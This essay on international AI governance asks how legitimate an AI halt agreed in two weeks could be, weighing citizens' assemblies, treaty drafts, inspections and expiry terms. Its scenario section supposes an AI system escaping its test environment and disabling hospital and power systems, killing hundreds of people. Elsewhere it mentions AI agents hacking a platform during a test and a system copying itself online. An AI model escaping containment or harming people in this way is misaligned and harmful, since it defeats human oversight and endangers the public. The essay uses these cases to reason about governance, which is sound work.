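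AI summaries can also distort what people said. Landemore cites an investigation by *The Economist* that compared 25 leading models with surveys from 88 countries. The models' answers often reflected more extreme values than the average respondent's, and some were more secular or individualist than those of any society surveyed. Having several models summarise the same public responses would expose some of the differences between models, but a few companies would still control all the models, and a rule limiting AI might restrict those same companies.

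Governments with very little time could even use AI models to predict what citizens would say. In the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Deliberative Approaches to Inclusive Governance*, Liz Barry and Joseph Gubbels criticise such simulations for replacing real participation. Even if the prediction were accurate, no citizens would have taken part.

### An assembly as a witness

In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, Landemore and Tang (2026) want a global citizens' assembly to help rivals trust one another. They compare the AI race to the "stag hunt" from game theory. Hunters who stay together can catch a stag and eat for days, but if one of them leaves to catch a hare, the stag escapes. Every hunter prefers the stag, but will settle for a hare if he expects the others to leave.

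Suppose a shared slowdown is worth 10 to each of five governments, racing is worth 4, and slowing down while anyone else races is worth nothing. A government should then slow down if it thinks there is more than a 40 per cent chance that all four others will. If the four decide independently, it has to be about 80 per cent sure that each one will slow down.

Landemore and Tang think this confidence requires verification and a witness every side believes. In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to give independent evaluators the same kind of access as employees. But the companies engage these evaluators and define the risk thresholds themselves, so a favourable report is unlikely to reassure a rival company, let alone a rival government. Landemore and Tang therefore propose an assembly that represents humanity's diversity and is independent of both AI companies and national governments.

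An assembly like that could judge whether the thresholds were acceptable, which is partly a question of values. It would be much less useful for finding out whether a laboratory in another country was secretly training a new system, because its members would depend on the evaluators for that information. A suspicious government would ask who had chosen and briefed both groups. The proposal also depends on the race being a stag hunt. If racing alone were worth 12, a government would race even if a trustworthy witness made it certain that the others would slow down.

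A new global assembly could not do this within two weeks. The Global Assembly needed a local partner in each of 100 places before it could recruit anyone. Landemore's August essay proposes a faster sequence that starts with a worldwide consultation through AI chatbots, then moves to live online deliberation, and then to national assemblies and a global one. She expects the first stage to take months to produce a draft and the full process to take years. But the five governments would most need a witness after signing, when each wanted to know whether the others were complying. They could write the limit in two weeks and commit in the text to setting up the assembly.

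### Small samples and other people's questions

An obvious objection to all these assemblies is their small size. With a perfectly random sample, the margin of error around an even split is about 10 percentage points for 100 people and 5 for 447, which is precise enough to detect strong agreement. But a global draw of 100 people would leave out a country with 1 per cent of the world's population more than a third of the time, and would include anyone from a country of one million only about once in 80 draws.

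In a conversation published by moda, Tang replies that larger groups tend to reach the same conclusions as smaller ones, so choosing a sample by lottery saves time. Tang concedes that most people are never invited, and wants other ways for them to take part.

A low response rate is a more serious problem than a small sample. Fewer than one in 100 of Taiwan's text messages produced a valid reply. *Deliberative Polling on Utilizing AI to Enhance Information Integrity* (Liu, 2024) reports that 436 people completed the whole process. Of these, 88 per cent had at least a college education and 93 per cent used a computer or the internet at work. Sending ten times as many texts would probably have brought in more people like them. The Global Assembly reached poorer people by knocking on doors, which is slow. A hurried consultation is therefore likely to miss the people who are hardest to reach,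 however many others it includes.

The organisers of an assembly also decide what it discusses. A committee of experts chose the Global Assembly's question, according to Global Assembly's *The Core Assembly process*. Curato and colleagues found that some members thought their task was to learn rather than to deliberate, and that challenges to mainstream ideas about sustainability were hard to see in the proceedings. In an AI emergency, five governments could ask an assembly how long a halt should last without asking whether there should be one. An earlier version of Landemore and Tang's idea, in Fortune (2023), suggests a partial remedy. The UN would commission the deliberation, others would design it, and former members of citizens' assemblies would help govern it. Members could also have the right to call their own experts and add a question.

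The political scientist John Dryzek, in a foreword to the evaluation by Curato and colleagues, argues that critics should compare a global assembly with existing alternatives, such as haphazard UN consultations and campaign groups based mostly in rich countries. In a two-week negotiation, the alternative might be no public involvement at all, which makes even an unrepresentative panel look better. The panel still might not persuade anyone who wasn't involved. Welp (2026), in *Why citizens' assemblies can't tackle populism*, doubts that such panels can restore public trust.

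### Choosing the panel in advance

If recruitment takes most of the time, governments can recruit people before the emergency. *Leaping Beyond the Intelligence Curse* argues for citizens' panels that can reconvene quickly. A standing panel would already have interpreters, equipment and a basic knowledge of AI. Governments could convene it on day 1, spend three days preparing a briefing, and leave five days for discussion. At six hours a day, that would be 30 hours, less than half of what the Global Assembly had but far more than one afternoon.

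Five days would be enough for the panel to answer a narrow question, such as which services a halt must exempt. The panel would also have to report while negotiators could still change the text. If it reported on day 10, they could spend the last four days responding.

Members of a standing panel, unlike those of a new one, gradually become experts and stop resembling the public, and companies have time to identify and lobby them. Replacing a third of the members each year would help with both problems. A panel that meets only in emergencies might also lose members who forget they belong to it, so it would need regular work. Connected by Data's *OpenGovHub discussion* (2024) describes one possibility, regional panels that send public delegates to AI summits. Democracy Without Borders reported plans in 2024 for a permanent global citizens' assembly, and the Citizens' Track on AI is now campaigning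 to make global citizen deliberation part of international AI governance.

### Debating the mandate in advance

The public can also debate before an emergency what officials may do during one. The essay *What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide* rates assemblies as well suited to stating a society's values and to reviewing afterwards whether officials acted legitimately. It considers them badly suited to diagnosing a technical incident, which requires speed, expertise and sometimes secret information. For choosing the emergency response, the essay proposes that an assembly set limits beforehand and that officials act within them.

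For example, an assembly might agree that governments may halt the training of certain AI systems for up to 90 days once two independent laboratories have confirmed a specified danger. It might also rule out detaining engineers or cutting off hospitals. In an emergency, officials would have to show only that the conditions were met. People would have taken part in making the rule, but not in deciding to use it. Their advance consent would be more specific than the consent states gave to the Security Council by joining the UN.

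But the actual emergency may be one that nobody described in advance. If the mandate covers only dangerous biological abilities and the emergency is an AI system that copies itself across the internet, officials must either stretch the wording or act without a mandate. Broad wording avoids this problem but makes the mandate easier to abuse.

Old mandates can mislead too. *World citizen assembly about AI announcement*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a hypothetical world assembly on the climate in the early 1970s. Its members might have decided that air pollution was urgent and that climate change could wait, and later governments could have used that decision to justify delay. The conclusions of an assembly on AI would go out of date much faster, so its mandate should probably expire after a year or two unless a new group renews it.

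### Comment after adoption

Federal agencies in the United States have long consulted people after some rules take effect. They normally have to publish a proposed rule, invite comments and consider them before issuing the final version. The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 lets them skip these steps for "good cause", when the steps would be impracticable, unnecessary or contrary to the public interest. Agencies often use this exception to issue an interim rule that applies at once, and ask for comments afterwards. People who object can ask a court to decide whether the agency had good cause.

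*Federal Rulemaking* (2012), a report by the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined a sample of major rules that agencies issued without a prior proposal between 2003 and 2010. Agencies had asked for comments on more than half of these rules. In about a third of those cases, they had not responded to the comments they received. When they did respond, they often changed the rule.

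Comment after adoption can therefore matter, but "often" overstates its influence. An agency that has decided to change a rule has to publish a new version and usually answers comments when it does, while an agency that wants to keep the rule can leave it in force without responding. The rules on which agencies answered comments are thus the ones most likely to have changed. Even if all of them had changed, they would make up only about two thirds of the rules on which agencies had asked for comments.

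Late comments are also weaker because by then companies have spent money on complying and officials have defended the rule in public. US law does little to correct this. In *Little Sisters of the Poor v. Pennsylvania* (2020), the Supreme Court declined to require proof that an agency had kept an open mind about comments on its interim rules.

An international AI limit would have no equivalent of the American courts unless its negotiators created one. They could instead make the limit's duration depend on how they handle public comments. For example, any government or organisation could have 60 days to comment, and the limit would end on day 120 unless the negotiators had published a reply to the main objections and voted again. They could still write a dismissive reply and renew the limit unchanged, so a standing panel or a group of states outside the talks should judge whether the reply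 was adequate.

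## An AI agreement made in two weeks: what it could keep and what it would give up

### Why governments might have only two weeks

In the summer of 2026, AI agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, during an OpenAI test. *Statement* (Aguirre, 2026) recounts that the UN-backed Independent International Scientific Panel on AI warned in September that safeguards were "unravelling". In a November update from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, every author thought that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. If AI systems did most of the research, a dangerous ability could appear in one laboratory and then in several others before a treaty conference could convene.

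There are good reasons to doubt this urgency. The estimates can move a long way at once, since before that update even the author who expected such AI soonest gave only even odds of its arriving before 2029. Google DeepMind reported in October that it saw no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, although its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, said in November that AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in recent gains. Fast research also need not produce a two-week deadline. In many emergencies the dangerous system would already be in use, and engineers would do more good by shutting it down than diplomats would by stopping new training. According to a commentary listed on Just Security's *AI & Emerging Technology* page, Americans misread China's capabilities when they fear that pacing their own development would let China win. If so, the United States would have time for longer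 talks.

Given these replies, a two-week deadline is unlikely in any given year, but that is a weak argument against preparing for one. If the chance were 5 per cent a year, it would be about 40 per cent over ten years, and drafting a text in advance would take little more than some officials' time.

Diplomats already have several places to discuss AI, including the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Its consultations drew more than 1,500 written submissions in six months, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*. Governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups ranked safety first. A halt for safety would therefore mean asking many governments to act on a concern they consider less pressing than getting AI.

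Aguirre reports that at the UN General Assembly in September, 22 countries led by Finland and Norway declared that AI must stay under human control, Secretary-General António Guterres called for "responsible pacing", and President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI. In November, the British prime minister's office announced that Britain intends to use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use.

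No fast agreement could work unless the American government changed its position. Chesterman (2026), in *Architecture Without an Architect?*, argues that major changes in world institutions require a crisis, as the League of Nations required the First World War. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, think mutual restraint is already the rational choice for both the United States and China. The two countries' leaders do at least talk to each other. Trump and President Xi Jinping were due to meet two weeks after Hendrix (2026) wrote *AI Governance Reaches Crisis Point Ahead of Trump-Xi Summit*.

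### Four ways to prepare

Wilkinson and colleagues want governments to draft treaties before a crisis. Their example is the Kigali Amendment of 2016, in which governments agreed to phase down a group of coolant gases. A full American-led draft had existed for years before enough governments supported the idea, so they could agree quickly once the support was there. They think this approach can work for AI only if states decide the main duties and how to handle violations in advance, write the rest in modules that fit different crises, and have existing bodies ready to enforce the result.

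The Kigali Amendment is good evidence that countries can hold a draft until politics change. It is weaker evidence about an AI emergency, because it amended a treaty that had been running for almost thirty years, and no disaster determined its timing. Meeting the first condition is also most of the difficult work. But drafting in calm conditions gives many more countries time to take part. Wilkinson and colleagues suggest the Global Dialogue as a place for informal talks.

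Koh and Walton (2026), in *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders’ Wakeup Call*, argue that technology leaders' warnings demand urgent international legal efforts. The law offers routes of very different speeds:

- A Security Council resolution could bind every state within days, but nearly all of them would be as excluded as they were in 2001.
- A US-Chinese agreement could take effect at once and bind only those two until others joined. A joining state could apply it provisionally while its parliament considered ratification, as the Chernobyl conventions allowed.
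- A framework convention, the form that Villalobos and Maas (2024), in *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach*, examine, would set out general duties and leave the details to later agreements.
- The Elders, a group of independent world leaders, would have the General Assembly ask the International Law Commission, the UN's body of legal experts, to draft a treaty.

The last two would include far more countries and take years. The second of the two fast routes is easier to defend because other states could still refuse.

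A text for such an agreement already exists. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* accompanies the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. It would ban superintelligence, defined as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. The head of a new agency could change the treaty's limits on computing power immediately if waiting posed a security risk, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless a 15-member council approved it. The five permanent members of the Security Council would have seats but no vetoes, and ten elected members would represent the world's regions. Ten members would be a quorum and a majority of those voting would be enough, so as few as six countries could confirm a new limit for every party.

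That 30-day expiry is a better safeguard than any the UN Security Council put into Resolution 1373. The draft is much harsher towards outsiders. States that stay out could not own or run AI chips that might lead to superintelligence, and parties could attack facilities in those states as a last resort. The treaty would have no end date, and a party that left would have to give 12 months' notice and surrender or disable its large groups of chips. These terms make sense if a single superintelligence anywhere would kill everyone. A government that doubts this would see them as a small council claiming authority over countries that never joined. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) contains a very similar draft, and both texts describe their numerical limits as guesses.

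The international AI summits, which began at Bletchley Park in 2023, could offer a standing forum instead. *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Martinet and colleagues, 2025) proposes two tracks. A core group would discuss the governance of advanced AI, choose the hosts and set its own agenda, while a wider set of countries would discuss how AI can serve the public. The paper's list of 16 possible core members includes the United States, China, India and the EU, but no country in Africa or Latin America. Countries without the most capable AI systems could therefore help decide how to use the technology but not how to limit it. Velasco and colleagues defend the core group because small groups reach agreements more easily, and they also want to hear from poorer countries.

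The core group would meet at an annual summit, with interim meetings of ministers and technical experts. The chance that an annual summit falls within any given fortnight is about 4 per cent, so in an emergency these meetings would help mainly because the officials would already know one another.

### A hypothetical fortnight

Suppose an AI system in training at an American company breaks out of its test environment and disables the software of hospitals and power companies in eleven countries. Several hundred people die before engineers stop it. Chinese officials then report that a system in training in China is beginning to show the same ability. The American and Chinese governments expect other training runs of similar size to finish within a month, so they give their negotiators 14 days. On the last day they announce a 90-day halt to all runs at least that large and ask every state to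 join.

The table shows how those two weeks might go with no preparation, and how they might go if a draft text, a list of approved inspectors and a standing citizens' panel already existed.

| Days | Nothing prepared | Text, inspectors and panel ready |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | Each government asks its own companies what happened. Officials work out whom to call in the other capital. | Companies pause the runs voluntarily. Inspectors copy the records of the incident. Every UN member receives the draft that many of them helped to write. |
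| 3–5 | Negotiators argue about which runs to count and how to measure them. | Negotiators discuss three blanks in the draft: the size of run, the length of the halt and the exemptions. The panel studies its briefing. |
| 6–8 | Each side rejects the other's plan for inspections. | Experts from other states test the dangerous system. The panel discusses exemptions. |
| 9–11 | Negotiators drop inspections to meet the deadline. A few allies see part of the text. | The experts and the panel report. Regional groups send written objections. |
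| 12–14 | Lawyers finish overnight. Most governments learn the terms from the news. | Negotiators answer the objections and revise the text. Inspectors are at the largest data centres when the halt begins. |

Drafting the text would take little time in either version. *Large Language Models and International Law* tested AI models on drafting treaties, including a ban on AI in the control of nuclear weapons, and found that they can greatly speed up the work but may mislead lawyers. Reaching agreement takes longer, above all on inspections. Wilkinson and colleagues think that China cannot accept checks that give outsiders access to a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Without preparation, the two governments would probably postpone that dispute, as the test-ban negotiators did in 1963.

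The prepared version assumes that they settled it earlier, when calmer conditions gave them less reason to compromise. They may well not have done so, but other countries could prepare without them. The 22 governments behind the September declaration, or those that join the Manchester Compact, could write a draft, train inspectors and recruit a panel. American and Chinese negotiators short of time might then adopt much of this work because it was ready. For a country without frontier AI, writing the first draft may be the best chance to influence a deal it will not negotiate.

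### What each demand would lose

An agreement made in two weeks would meet most demands of legitimacy only in part. The table shows which parts of each demand negotiators could meet within the two weeks, meet beforehand, defer to a fixed date or give up. It assumes the prepared version.

| Demand | Met in time | Met beforehand | Deferred with a date | Sacrificed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal moral acceptability | Lawyers check the final text | A list of essential services to exempt | Hearings for people the halt harms | – |
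| Comparative benefit | Comparison with a voluntary pause | – | Comparison with a wider treaty | – |
| Effectiveness | – | – | Evidence that the danger has fallen | – |
| Institutional integrity | – | Inspectors' conduct in practice runs | A record of equal treatment | – |
| Epistemic quality | A second team repeats the key test | Agreed test methods | Wider scientific review | Open debate before the decision |
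| Participation by states without frontier AI | Comments on the blanks | Wording of the draft | A vote on renewal | A say in whether to start |
| Participation by the public | The panel's advice on exemptions | The panel's recruitment | Public comments | A wide public debate |
| Consent of democracies | – | Approval of the draft | Votes in parliaments | Consent to the first 90 days |
| Public reasons | The reasons and the experts' verdict | – | Release of some evidence | Full evidence |
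| Independent checks on companies | The incident and the largest sites | A list of approved inspectors | Smaller and hidden sites | – |
| Accountability | Published standards | – | Reports to a review body | Power to punish the founders |
| Revisability | An expiry date | – | The first vote on renewal | – |

Without preparation, the third column would be empty. Some of its items would move to the right. For example, governments could still recruit inspectors by day 60. Others would be lost, such as the chance to help write the draft, which two delegations would already have signed.

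The first four rows depend mainly on when evidence becomes available. Lawyers can check the text quickly, but they cannot foresee everyone it will hurt. The agreement can be compared with a voluntary pause immediately, because companies either stop when asked or they don't. Preparation makes the test of comparative benefit harder to pass, because a rushed US-Chinese text must then be better than a prepared draft with wider support. Effectiveness can only be judged later, even with preparation. Practice inspections can show that inspectors are competent, but only a real halt can show whether they treat an American company like any other.

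Consent is especially hard to obtain because one of the founders is not a democracy. Buchanan and Keohane's standard relies on the continuing consent of democratic states, so the United States could not satisfy it alone. Other democracies would have to provide most of the consent by voting within the 90 days. A parliament that had already approved the draft could hold this vote in an afternoon, but its earlier approval would not cover this particular halt.

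Accountability would be the hardest loss to recover. Even with preparation, nobody outside the two countries could impose a serious penalty on either government for a false alarm or an unfair inspection. The closest substitute is refusing to renew the halt, which does nothing for people already harmed.

### States without frontier AI

How much these states lose depends on what the agreement requires of them. A halt to the largest training runs imposes no direct duty on Ghana or Peru if no company there has a run of that size. Their people would still be affected, for example by getting better medical systems later, but the harm would be small over 90 days. On that view, leaving these states out for two weeks is a minor wrong.

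The view holds only while the agreement stays limited to large runs. Excluding states from the talks would be much more serious if joining meant accepting inspectors or staying out meant losing access to chips, because those states would then carry heavy duties under a text they had no part in writing. Many of them already have little say in AI governance. Chesterman cites a 2024 UN estimate that seven rich countries belonged to all seven of the most important AI initiatives, while a hundred others belonged to none.

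Negotiators could try to meet the demand for participation in time by sending the text to every government for comment on day 12. Without earlier preparation this would be a pretence, because a small foreign ministry could hardly translate the text in the time left, let alone consult anyone. The consultation would mean more if the ministry already knew the draft and had only three blanks to consider. Nigeria might then object within a day that the exemptions left out mobile banking. It still could not stop the two founders from starting the halt, so that part of the demand would remain unmet.

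Governments invited to join the agreement could consent to membership, which matters, but if they could only accept or refuse, they would have much less influence than those that helped write the terms. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), produced by a programme with Chinese and British leaders, calls for a system centred on the UN in which all countries are represented. A two-power agreement would fall well short of this. Governments outside the talks could point out that China has itself proposed a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization.

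### Giving reasons when the evidence is secret

By day 14, the two governments could publish an account of what happened, what they fear, why they chose 90 days, and what would persuade them to stop. They would have to withhold the method of attack from the public, and the United States would also be reluctant to show it to China. Each government would therefore have to judge the other's claims without all the evidence, as outsiders would.

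They could partly solve it by proving that the system has the ability without revealing how it works. For example, experts nominated by other states could build a copy of a hospital network, hide a secret phrase in it and see whether the AI system returned the phrase. They could publish the result, along with any disagreement among themselves, and withhold the details.

This test might take three or four days if the test network were already designed. It would show that this system can break into that kind of network, but not that other training runs are about to produce the same ability, which is the claim that justifies a worldwide halt. The founders would have to support that claim by publishing a forecast and its grounds, and setting a date for checking it. If nobody had prepared the test, the whole demand for evidence would move into the deferred column, and the agreement should say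 that the halt ends on day 30 unless independent experts have confirmed the danger by then.

### Checking what companies claim

Companies hold most of the facts in the first days. The company responsible for the incident might blame a rare fault to protect its business, and a rival might exaggerate the danger to stop everyone else's training. *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (Martin and Kelly, 2026) argues that governments can constrain frontier AI development in ways outsiders can verify and audit. How much inspectors could verify in 14 days depends on the claim.

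The easiest claim to check is that a known training run has stopped. Inspectors could see that the machines are off, but switching off a whole data centre would also cut off the hospitals and banks that rely on it, including those abroad. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* instead suggests limiting how fast chips can exchange data. A large training run needs thousands of chips to exchange data constantly, while answering users' questions needs far less. Inspectors could check the connections without seeing the model's weights, which might partly meet China's objection.

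Finding out what caused the incident is harder, though inspectors who copied the records on day 2 could compare them with the company's account. Nobody could rule out a hidden run in two weeks. The same draft gives parties 120 days just to list their larger groups of chips and move them into monitored facilities, a month longer than the halt in the scenario. The first halt would have to rely on satellite images, informers and some trust.

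Choosing inspectors could take the whole two weeks. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) proposes that a network of AI safety institutes, which are government testing bodies, oversee audits of companies and pause development where the risk is unacceptable. The existing network could not do this for a US-Chinese agreement, because China is not among the members that Velasco and colleagues list. The draft treaty requires both the inspected state and the state that requested the inspection to approve the team. This is fair, but quick only if both have approved the names beforehand. Inspectors also need more than access to a site. An article summarised on Just Security's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* page lists independence, information, money and the power to enforce decisions. A crisis may suddenly provide information, but the others require a budget and a mandate that were in place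 before the crisis.

### Two powers ruling the rest

Chesterman criticises the habit of writing that "we" must govern AI, because it hides who has the power to do so. Even a well-prepared halt would begin with the governments of the two countries with the strongest AI industries using that power to decide for everyone.

A short halt would not necessarily entrench the founders. If it stops only the largest training runs, companies elsewhere can keep working below the limit and catch up a little. A permanent limit would entrench the founders, because nobody else could ever build what they already have. The objection that the agreement entrenches them therefore gets stronger with each renewal, and outsiders most need power over the decision to renew.

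A seat at the review would achieve little without a vote. If nobody had set up a review body in advance, the founders could use the ten elected members of the UN Security Council, whom the General Assembly has already chosen from different regions. Renewal could require the consent of both founders and at least six of these ten, so any five could block it. A blocked renewal would end only the duties of other states, and the United States and China could keep restraining their own companies for as long as they liked. This answers an objection the founders might raise, that five countries without frontier AI should not be able to end a measure that protects everyone.

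States that join should also have the same right to request inspections in the United States and China as the founders have in theirs. States that stay out should face no penalty unless an independent finding shows that a run above the limit is taking place on their territory. A text written in two weeks should not include the power to attack facilities in non-member states. Since many governments rank capacity-building first, the founders could also offer them access to existing AI systems during the halt. This resembles the payments in Scharpf's three-country model. It would make the bargain fairer but would not give those governments a part in making it.

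### Urgency as a pretext

Officials can use an emergency to do what they already wanted to do. Heath (2026) argues in *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* that Trump's executive order on AI rests on broad executive discretion and is meant to bypass ordinary rule-making and accountability. Another article that Just Security summarises uses *Anthropic v. Department of War* to argue that courts must distinguish genuine security judgments from pretexts. No court could make that distinction for an agreement between the United States and China.

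Outsiders could still look for signs that the founders were using the emergency for other ends. A halt that stops the founders' own most valuable projects is less suspicious than one that mainly stops competitors, though companies with the best existing systems might welcome 90 days without new rivals. Clauses unrelated to the emergency, such as limits on chip exports or political speech by chatbots, would be easier to spot.

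This is a good reason for a narrow scope that covers one kind of activity, above one stated size, for one stated reason. But new technology soon falls outside a narrow rule. *Convergent Flexibility* (Canfil, 2026) compares two bans on chemical weapons. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 has only about 350 words, and governments interpreted it broadly through decades of new inventions. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 runs to more than 200 pages. When novichok nerve agents appeared, covering them took a difficult amendment that needed the agreement of the country that had invented them.

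A limit stated in computing power would become outdated even faster. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, notes that better algorithms and training data would let AI improve without exceeding it. Negotiators might therefore prefer a vague ban on "dangerous AI development", which would last longer but be much easier to abuse. A 90-day agreement mostly avoids this dilemma because a precise limit will not become badly outdated in that time. The founders therefore have little excuse for vague wording, and they can revise the number when they ask for renewal.

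### Temporary rules that stay

Emergency powers often outlast the emergency, and treaty-makers rarely plan for how a treaty will end. Finke examined a range of arms-control and environmental treaties and found that none set specific conditions for ending the treaty as a whole. The treaties mainly dealt with withdrawal by a single state.

Finke recommends that the limit last for a fixed period, during which a new organisation works out the conditions for safely relaxing it, and that states be able to withdraw on four months' notice. Four months is an estimate of how quickly an outsider could catch up, based on the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far, which took about that long. The withdrawal clause would be useless in a 90-day halt, which would end before the notice period did. During that first period, a state that changed its mind would have to rely on the expiry date.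 The right to withdraw would become important if the halt were renewed for a year.

Fixed dates also have drawbacks. Finke points out that companies confident of an expiry would use the halt to prepare a larger effort, and that lobbyists would concentrate on the renewal vote. If every laboratory restarted its largest run on day 91, the halt might only have postponed the race. The agreement could instead raise the permitted run size in steps, starting slightly above the old limit, with a few weeks of testing between steps. Each step should take effect automatically unless the review body votes to stop it, because a series of small delays could otherwise make the halt permanent.

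The founders should not decide when the emergency is over, because their interests could distort their judgement. A government whose companies had fallen behind might want to continue the halt, and one whose companies were about to overtake might want to end it. A separate body could end the halt before day 90. The UN's scientific panel could answer the factual questions of whether the system can still break into hospitals and whether the repairs work. The ten elected states could decide by simple majority whether the remaining danger justifies continuing the halt, which is a political question. Finke warns that states may be less willing to join if an expert council can overrule them, which is another reason to limit the experts to factual questions.

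The rule for what happens if the body fails to act matters more than who its members are. If the body never meets, loses its funding or cannot agree, the halt should end. The founders would then have a strong reason to keep the body working, since they could not extend the halt without it.

### Delay is also a decision without consent

Some people would object to spending even two weeks on these terms. Miotti (2026) argues in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* that governments should not wait for another warning shot. People outside the talks have agreed to neither a hurried halt nor the danger of going without one. If the chance of another disaster were 1 per cent a week, waiting a year for a properly negotiated treaty would expose them to a risk of about 41 per cent. Even at 0.1 per cent a week, the risk would be 5 per cent.

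This is a strong argument for stopping the largest runs before most governments have been consulted. Lack of consent counts against inaction as well as action, because every option available on day 14 imposes something on people who did not choose it. The argument also explains why a small group might be entitled to start a halt but not to continue it. Once the runs have stopped, consulting other countries no longer exposes anyone to the danger those runs posed, so the case for excluding those countries is much weaker.

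The halt could also harm people who did not agree to it, such as patients who might have benefited from a medicine that a new AI system would have found. That harm may be easy to justify for ninety days but not for ten years. Governments that cite the harm of delay to justify starting the halt should have to publish new estimates of both that harm and the harm the halt causes before any vote to renew it.
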